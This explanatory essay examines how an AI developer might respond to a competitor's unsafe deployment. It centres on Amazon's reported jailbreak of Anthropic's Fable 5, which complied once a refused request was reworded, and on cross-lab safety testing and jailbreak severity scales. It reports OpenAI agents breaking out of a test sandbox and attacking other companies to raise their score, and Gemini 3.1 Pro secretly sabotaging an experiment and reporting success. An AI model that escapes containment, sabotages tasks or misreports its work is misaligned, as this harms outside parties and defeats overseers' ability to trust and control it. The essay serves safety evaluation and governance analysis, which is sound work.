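# What an AI developer should do when a competitor deploys a system it believes is unsafe

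## What is the problem, and what choices does the developer have?

Sometimes an AI company (the developer) concludes that a system released by another company (the competitor) is dangerous. The developer's engineers may have found a way to get the competitor's model to explain how to make a biological weapon, or seen it encourage suicidal users. They may also suspect that the competitor no longer fully controls the AI systems that write its code. The developer has no authority over the competitor, so it cannot search its computers, order a recall or overrule its managers. It also sells a rival product, so it stands to gain if the competitor withdraws the system. Amazon, which builds its own models, was in roughly this position when it reported a flaw in Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

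A developer's commercial interest makes its warning harder to believe. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. A warning about one named competitor would probably raise the same suspicion more strongly, because the developer's gain is easier to see.

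### The deployment problem

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave an early statement of the dilemma in *Racing through a minefield* (2022) and named it the "deployment problem". He asked what a company should do when it may be about to build an extremely powerful and possibly dangerous AI system. The company may cause a global catastrophe if it rushes, but someone less cautious may get there first if it waits. Karnofsky compared this to a race through a minefield in which every runner wants to lead and a single exploding mine endangers them all.

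The hope, as Karnofsky put it, is that cautious companies and governments together always have enough power to contain the incautious ones: to stop them from deploying dangerous systems, or to stop those systems from causing a catastrophe. The suggested means included:

- technical work on safety, and demonstrations that convince others a danger is real
- deals between companies that take pressure out of the race
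- sharing safety findings widely while keeping back whatever would help a careless rival catch up
- monitoring by states, with the power to stop dangerous projects
- deploying safe systems that help defend against unsafe ones

The company Karnofsky describes was deciding what to do with its own unreleased system, and a careless rival was only a future concern. Here, the rival's system is already in use. In both cases, the decision depends on how safe the developer's own systems are compared with others', and Karnofsky warned that a company can easily convince itself that its own are safer.

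People also disagree about why companies race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives the common account in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone slowed down. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, strongly rejects the idea that everyone wants to slow down and feels forced to race. A competitor that would like to be careful but fears losing ground may accept a deal with the developer, while one that sees no danger has no reason to and will need either better evidence or an order from someone with authority over it.

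### Three kinds of danger

Deployment means making a system available for use, whether to the public, selected customers or the company's own staff. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a deployed system can do. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, using filters to block dangerous exchanges, monitoring how people use the system, and securing the model's weights, the numbers a thief could use to run a copy. "Unsafe" can mean at least three things, which call for different responses.

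**Misuse** is when a person deliberately uses the system to do harm, for example to carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Attackers usually rely on a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. One capable attacker may be enough to cause the harm, so the number of ordinary users matters little. The risk depends much more on what other models offer, since an attacker shut out of the competitor's system may use another. But another model may not be a full substitute. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers may not know which model would help them most, and may get more from two models together than from either alone. Warning others about the system can also be hazardous, because a working jailbreak is as useful to an attacker as to the engineer who has to fix it.

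**Accidents** are failures in ordinary use, where nobody intends harm. Williams and colleagues list bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and damage to users' mental health as examples, and expect such harms to grow with the number of people exposed. A fault that seriously harms one user in a million each year would harm about 10 people a year if the system had 10 million users, and about 500 if it had 500 million. If a second company's system has the same fault, it harms additional people, whatever the first company does. Unlike most victims of misuse, users can protect themselves from accidents if they learn of the fault.

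*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines **loss of control** as scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It lists three conditions: a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, and others think such catastrophes are implausible.

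*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines loss of control more narrowly, as a state in which people can no longer reliably check, reverse or halt the changes that AI systems make to a company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. A developer that accuses a competitor of "losing control" needs to say which definition it means, because evidence for the narrower claim falls far short of proving the wider one.

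An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 lies somewhere between an accident and a full loss of control. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity test. They then attacked other companies' systems over the internet to raise their score, and got into those of Hugging Face and Modal Labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Warning customers does little against this kind of danger, because an AI system can harm companies that don't use it. Someone has to get the competitor to change how it trains, contains or monitors its systems. The developer's own systems may also have the same fault. Amodei acknowledged similar, less severe incidents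 at Anthropic, and urged every leading company to act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own.

These risks also add up across companies. Williams and colleagues imagine a system with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, and observe that a second such system could double the risk. If the two chances are independent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, and with ten such systems it is about 9.6%. Assuming independence may be too optimistic, because escaped systems might exchange code and strategies.

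### Safety frameworks, absolute risk and marginal risk

The obvious way to judge a competitor is by its safety framework, the company's published policy on which safeguards it requires at each level of capability. Most frameworks follow an if-then pattern: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain protections in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For models at that level, the company plans filters, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights.

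Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with one by October 2025. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

Frameworks are awkward to judge competitors by because each company writes its own. Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. So the developer may believe that the competitor has broken its own published policy, which outsiders can sometimes check. Or it may believe that the competitor has followed a policy that is too weak, which is a disagreement about standards and much harder to settle.

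Companies also measure risk in two ways. Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to some baseline, such as a world without AI models, the models of 2023, or a world where a competitor's system already exists. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are too rare for good estimates of absolute risk.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 1% without capable AI models. The competitor releases a model with weak safeguards, and the chance rises to 4%. The developer then releases an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards, and the chance rises only to 4.2%, because most attackers who wanted such help already had it. Measured against the world just before each release, the competitor's model added 3 percentage points and the developer's added 0.2. If the developer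 had released first, its model would have added the 3 points and the competitor's the 0.2, but the total risk would still be 4.2%.

A competitor warned about its system can reply that a third company's model already gives attackers the same help, so withdrawing its own would change little. That reply is sometimes right about misuse. It is much weaker for accidents, where each exposed user adds a chance of harm, and for loss of control, where each additional system adds a chance of disaster. Some companies also apply this reasoning to themselves, with clauses that let them lower their own safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. The fear is that such clauses will lead to a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its safeguards because others have.

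### The choices

The developer has seven options. None lets it control the competitor's system, so each works only if someone else responds.

| Choice | What the developer does | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Tells the competitor about the danger before telling anyone else | Whether the competitor believes the warning and acts |
| Report to a government | Gives its evidence to officials | Whether they have the power and expertise to act |
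| Public statement | Describes the danger openly | Whether people trust a rival's word |
| Support for whistleblowers | Helps protect people who disclose wrongdoing or danger learned through their work | Whether anyone with inside knowledge comes forward |
| Continued competition | Keeps building and selling its own system | Whether customers or other companies follow its example |
| Pause | Stops its own development or deployment | Whether others stop too or use the time to pull ahead |
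| Assistance | Offers the competitor a fix, a safeguard or expert help | Whether the competitor accepts help from a rival |

Reporting to a government and speaking publicly are both forms of escalation. A company that reports another company is in a very different position from a whistleblower, who is an individual and often risks a job or a lawsuit. A pause can be unilateral, meaning the developer stops regardless of what others do. It can also rest on a conditional commitment, which binds the developer only if competitors behave in a stated way. For example, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

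The developer can combine these options. It might send the competitor a jailbreak in confidence along with a filter that blocks it, go to a government if the competitor doesn't fix the problem within a few weeks, and publish an account once the fix is in place, while selling its own product as before. The order matters because some steps, unlike a pause, are irreversible. The developer cannot take back a published jailbreak, and once officials have the evidence, they decide what to do with it.

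### Cooperate, compete or escalate

Three broad positions run through the public debate.

- **Cooperate.** Companies should agree on common safety standards and a common pace, as Amodei proposed for those in democratic countries, with the backing of major developers according to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.
- **Compete.** Careful companies should stay at the front, because if they stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace; Anthropic gives this reason in its framework, and Karnofsky defends a version of it.
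- **Escalate.** Governments should set the limits, a view with support from the more than 1,200 AI company employees who, Axios reported in July 2026, had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development.

The same people often hold more than one of these positions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause, wants Anthropic's example to lead other companies to raise their standards, and asks for legislation. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal and had earlier said that OpenAI helped word the employees' petition.

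These statements are all about the speed of the whole industry. A developer with evidence about one competitor's system has a narrower decision to make. As a first move, those who favour cooperation would have it warn the competitor privately and offer help, those who favour competition would have it build a safer product, and those who favour escalation would have it contact a regulator.

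## What happened when Amazon reported a flaw in Anthropic's model?

In June 2026 Amazon told senior US officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. The next day the government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, from all customers. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US had used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

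### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use such models to defend their own software. Fable 5 went to the general public with stronger protections, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block what looks like help with a cyberattack.

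Amazon's researchers began testing Fable 5 almost immediately. Anthropic shared their paper with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, and she described it in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused their first request but cooperated when they reworded it, and after several manual steps they had working test scripts. In one case, according to Anthropic, the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

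On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had a call with White House officials about an unrelated topic. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026), citing two sources familiar with Amazon, that Jassy brought up the jailbreak and that the officials encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because cyberattacks threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to him the same day and stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models.

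Senior officials met the next morning, 12 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* gives two accounts of what happened next. An official said the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without explaining it.

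Amodei then joined three calls with senior officials. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that he argued the bypass was narrow and far less dangerous than one that would remove the safeguards altogether. The officials had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Amodei asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

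### Why an order about foreign nationals removed the models for everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). It did not tell the company to shut anything down. The restriction on foreign persons was the more damaging part, because US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as equivalent to sending it abroad (a "deemed export"). Anthropic therefore needed a licence to provide the models to a Canadian engineer in Texas, just as it did for a customer in Toronto, and also to provide them to its own foreign employees.

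The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A payment card or an internet address may show where someone lives, but not their citizenship. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Switching both models off for everyone was the only way to be sure of complying. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

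Lutnick's order also rested on a new legal basis, because it treated remote use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

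### How serious was the jailbreak?

Over the following two weeks, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the single exploit demonstration, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which belongs to Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line.

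On these tasks, the marginal risk of the jailbroken Fable 5 was close to zero, since an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic, which had a great deal at stake, ran the comparison itself, and it covered only what Amazon had tried. A jailbreak that exposes easy flaws in a test might also work on harder targets, where the underlying model outperforms its rivals. Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any such ability. The administration says the workaround opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

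The outside assessments fit Anthropic's version better. Moussouris concluded that the researchers had asked for the kind of help that defenders need every day, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic gave her the paper, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, also doubted that the finding was severe. GeekWire reports his view that Fable had found bugs in at least four programs, but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information."

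The government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards from before and after the incident. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". That wording is Anthropic's, and it describes the safeguards as a whole, not Amazon's finding. At a House committee hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, was asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis. He replied that assessment was the job of another part of the department, and named CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). If CAISI thought well of the original safeguards, it is hard to tell which technical judgement the order was based on.

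The officials did have reason to be alarmed by any sign that the safeguards were failing, because Anthropic had said repeatedly that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without them. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if people can easily jailbreak Fable, it could pose national security risks large enough to prompt government intervention in other technologies. On 12 June officials had Amazon's findings and the NSA's view of them, but not the comparison with weaker models that Anthropic later published.

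### How the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. On 18 June four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had used, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

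Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and that Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations.

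Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. It also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that defenders do such routine work all day, and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos. She also expected other American developers to adopt oversensitive filters to avoid similar treatment.

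Anthropic made several promises to the government at the same time:

- early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work with other companies on a voluntary security standard

It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift the restrictions.

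### The administration's account and the disputed facts

Administration officials blamed Anthropic's attitude more than the jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then acted reluctantly. An official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. The company replied that the government had explicitly approved the release, and a source close to it denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. The two sides may partly disagree about what counted as refusing. Amodei declined to withdraw the model on the spot, but he asked for details of the flaw, which is different from refusing to fix it.

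It is also unclear whether Amazon warned Anthropic before Jassy raised the matter with officials. Herrera and Nolan report that it promptly did, but Anthropic's published timeline includes no such warning. Any warning would have given Anthropic at most two days to act, because Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Jassy spoke to Bessent on 11 June.

Accounts also differ on whether the government asked for Amazon's opinion. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was responding to a request for feedback, but Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy raised the subject himself. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. A company is easier to accuse of attacking a rival if it volunteers the information than if it is answering an official's question.

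Amazon may not have been the only company to report a flaw. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning, and Fox Business reported that five others had found a workaround. Neither named the companies. CyberScoop mentioned reports from Amazon and one other security researcher. If the five companies had each found a jailbreak independently, the government had much better evidence than if they were repeating what they had heard about Amazon's.

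Amazon's report may have mattered less than the sequence of events suggests, and most plausibly triggered a decision that some in the government already favoured. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Some officials had wanted controls for weeks. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China, and the NSA was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that suspected use of Mythos by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the decision. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

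### Amazon was more than a competitor

Amazon competes with Anthropic but also profits from its success. According to GeekWire, Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest as much as $20 billion more. In July, Amazon reported quarterly net income of $62.6 billion. Fortune (2026) noted that this included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's chips, among others, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. It also sells access to the models through Amazon's cloud. Amazon was one of the first Glasswing partners and used Mythos to look for flaws in its own software.

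Amazon's motives are less suspect than a typical rival's, because these ties meant it stood to lose a great deal if Anthropic suffered. The ties also gave its warning unusual weight with officials. Sacks could describe the source as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, and Jassy could reach the Treasury Secretary within hours. A developer that only competes with Anthropic would have struggled more to be believed, and a smaller one might not have reached anyone senior. The quick response in June is therefore a poor guide to how officials would treat an ordinary competitor's report.

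### What Amazon could not control

Jassy probably did not ask for the government's response. According to Herrera and Nolan, he raised a concern about every leading company's models, but the government acted only against Anthropic. Officials also chose a legal tool that affected much more than the flaw. Mythos 5 went offline along with Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 was the version meant for trusted defenders. Amazon's cloud customers and its own engineers also lost access, and some of the engineers joked that the company had "snitched".

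The effects spread to people who had no part in the dispute. Nolan quotes a British member of parliament who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Nolan also quotes French politicians who took the shutdown as proof that Europe should not depend on American AI. When OpenAI announced its next models on 26 June, it limited them at first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

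Amazon got the flaw fixed within three weeks. A private report might have achieved the same without the shutdown, or Anthropic might have dismissed the flaw as minor, as it did publicly on 12 June. Once Jassy had spoken to Bessent, Amazon could no longer find out which would have happened. Amazon stepped back from the negotiations and later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence.

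A developer in Amazon's position can still decide what its report contains. Amazon could have tested the same tasks on several rival models before the call and told officials how much of the danger was specific to Fable 5. It could also have proposed a remedy, such as a new filter by a fixed date. Officials already inclined to act might have ignored both, but they would have had the comparison before choosing between a fix and a recall.

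## How can the developer tell whether a competitor's system is unsafe?

The developer can usually see how a competitor's system responds, but it sees little of the competitor's other safeguards, such as monitoring by staff. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to answer reworded requests, but Amazon did not know whether Anthropic's staff would have noticed a real attacker doing the same thing.

### What an outsider can and cannot see

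The developer can buy access to a public model and test it. The developer can also study reported incidents and read the system card, a document in which a company describes a new model's abilities and safety tests.

Independent groups also publish tests. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each to break, while those on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held. FAR.AI tested all four models under identical conditions and sells none of them, so its results are more credible than a rival's.

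Published jailbreak rates need careful reading because attackers can try more than once. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a fourfold difference. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once about 95% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 51% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which is less than a twofold difference.

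Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five evaluations and also checks whether models still answer harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would look ideal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades companies rather than individual models. It gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and its highest grade to Anthropic, partly for transparency. A low grade may mean that the company publishes little, which is weaker evidence against its product than a successful jailbreak.

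An outsider can't see how the competitor trained the model, how well it protects the weights, or which systems it uses only internally. Outsiders can't see most monitoring either. For example, Anthropic backs up Fable 5's classifiers with access controls and offline monitoring, so a tester who gets a harmful answer may never learn whether someone later flagged the account. These gaps matter most for loss of control, where the danger may come from agents that the competitor uses only internally, to work on its own code.

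Published policies also change quickly. Three new versions of Anthropic's safety framework took effect between late April and early July 2026. Before accusing the competitor of breaking its policy, the developer has to check which version applied at the time.

Terms of service can restrict testing too. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in August 2025 because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly violated Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. The alleged violation concerned building a rival product, and the two companies published safety tests of each other's models the same month. A ban on building competing models doesn't necessarily rule out safety testing, but terms differ, and a tester's jailbreak attempts look much like real attacks. Written permission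 would protect the developer, but asking for it would alert the competitor to the test.

### Three judgements and how they go wrong

Williams and colleagues divide the comparison with a competitor into three steps. They intended the steps for companies that want to lower their own safeguards because a rival's are weaker, but a developer that wants to warn others about a rival's system has to make the same judgements.

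The developer must first decide whether the competitor's model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. Companies find this hard to judge even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025 before it had determined whether the model required them. An outsider will typically overestimate the model. If it relies on system cards, it may be comparing results from incompatible tests or repeating a company's exaggerated claims. A fluent answer about a pathogen is also weak evidence of danger until a specialist has checked that it is correct and goes beyond what a textbook offers. The developer can also underestimate the model, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could do after a jailbreak.

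The developer also needs to judge whether the competitor's safeguards are weaker than they should be, or weaker than its own. Developers usually err by underestimating them, since a competitor may keep some protections secret for security reasons, and different techniques can achieve the same result. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to judge someone else's reliably.

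Finally, the developer has to judge whether the system changes total risk. The system adds little misuse risk if attackers already know of an equally helpful model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. A company defending its own weak safeguards will be tempted to assume all three conditions hold, but one accusing a rival is more likely to forget about alternative models. Anthropic's replication of Amazon's tests on weaker models shows why the accuser should check the alternatives.

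A developer that is 80% sure of each of the three judgements should be only about 51% sure that all three are right, if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because commercial interest pushes them in the same direction. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safety measures and underrate their competitors', and that competitive pressure can make this worse.

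The developer can reduce bias in its test of the competitor's system by deciding what counts as a failure before running it. It should also give its own model the same test and hide from the graders which model wrote which answer. Having an outside group repeat the test removes more doubt than any of these steps.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Both companies relaxed some "model-external safeguards", which are protections placed around a model rather than trained into it. The results therefore apply more to the models than to the products customers used.

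| What OpenAI tested | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Users tried to extract a password from the model's hidden instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false statements | Factual questions, without web access | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors |
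| Scheming, such as lying about finished work | 13 scenarios, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall, with almost no difference between the two companies |

The jailbreak result is the most useful warning for a developer that wants to accuse a rival. An automated grader had scored the answers, but when OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures, they concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between the companies. The grader tended to misclassify polite redirections as compliance, more often with the Claude models. If OpenAI had published the raw scores, it would have accused Anthropic of a weakness that was largely a fault in its own grader.

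When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, it found more cause for concern in the older chat models than in the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 and similar models were susceptible to misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that the tests had identified room for improvement, including in how its models cooperated with harmful requests.

OpenAI cautioned against sweeping conclusions because it knew its own models better and had designed almost all the scheming scenarios to make its own smaller reasoning models fail. The tests showed what models might attempt under artificial pressure, but did not estimate how often they would do so in ordinary use.

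Companies have kept testing each other's models since then, as Amazon did with Fable 5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), a study with co-authors from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, tested models from six companies in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an agent at a fictional AI project disagreed with an experiment it had to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported success. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did.

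Lynch and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models. They refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models may have equally bad faults that a different scenario would expose. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini's output also included remarks that the situation might be a test. The sample is small too. A model that never fails in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 16%, the upper end of the 95% interval they use. A developer could fairly tell Google that this behaviour recurs and hand over the transcripts, but the results don't justify telling the public that Google's model is the most dangerous.

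### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Researchers consistently find ways around safeguards, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out. So the existence of a jailbreak says little about a competitor, and the developer needs some way to judge how bad it is. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the severity scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

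- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The total score determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

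One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In the example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool could. The assessor first scores the capability gain, which is substantial compared with what attackers had at the time. The other three scores depend on whether the same technique finds other flaws, how much work remains before an attack, and who could get hold of the technique. The assessor adds the four scores and may then raise the level because the flaw was new and affected so much software.

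If a model finds Log4Shell today, the assessment ends at the first step. Scanners already detect the flaw, so there is no capability gain and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing it would have done before the flaw was known.

Amazon's finding might also get a very low score, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same tasks. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that gives this result, though measuring against existing tools is reasonable in itself. The discoverability score depends partly on the developer's own conduct. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero and one that is already public gets the maximum, so a developer that publishes a jailbreak raises its severity score.

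In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the one security teams use for ordinary software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

Anthropic's draft covers only cyberattacks. A developer that had extracted instructions for a biological weapon from a competitor's system could use the same four criteria, but would need biologists to set the scores. The draft also omits loss of control and accidents, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user. It would give no score to the worst incident described so far, the escape of OpenAI agents from their test environment in July 2026, because the agents escaped without being jailbroken.

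### How sure should the developer be?

How sure the developer must be before taking a step depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *B* be the harm that the step would prevent if the danger is real, beyond what milder steps would prevent. Let *C* be the harm that the step would do if the danger is not real. The step is worth taking when the probability that the danger is real is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*).

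A false private warning wastes a few days of the competitor's engineering time, while a correct one may prevent serious harm. If the benefit of a correct warning is 20 times the harm of a false one, a probability of about 5% that the system is unsafe is enough to justify the warning. A mistaken government report can do far more damage, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. If the benefit of a correct report is only twice the harm of a mistaken one, the developer needs a probability of about 33%. A false public accusation harms the competitor, makes later warnings less credible and can't be taken back. That harm might be four times the benefit of a correct accusation, which would raise the threshold to 80%.

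| Step | Rough minimum confidence | Evidence the developer should have |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | 5% | A result its own staff can repeat, with the exact prompts, settings and model version |
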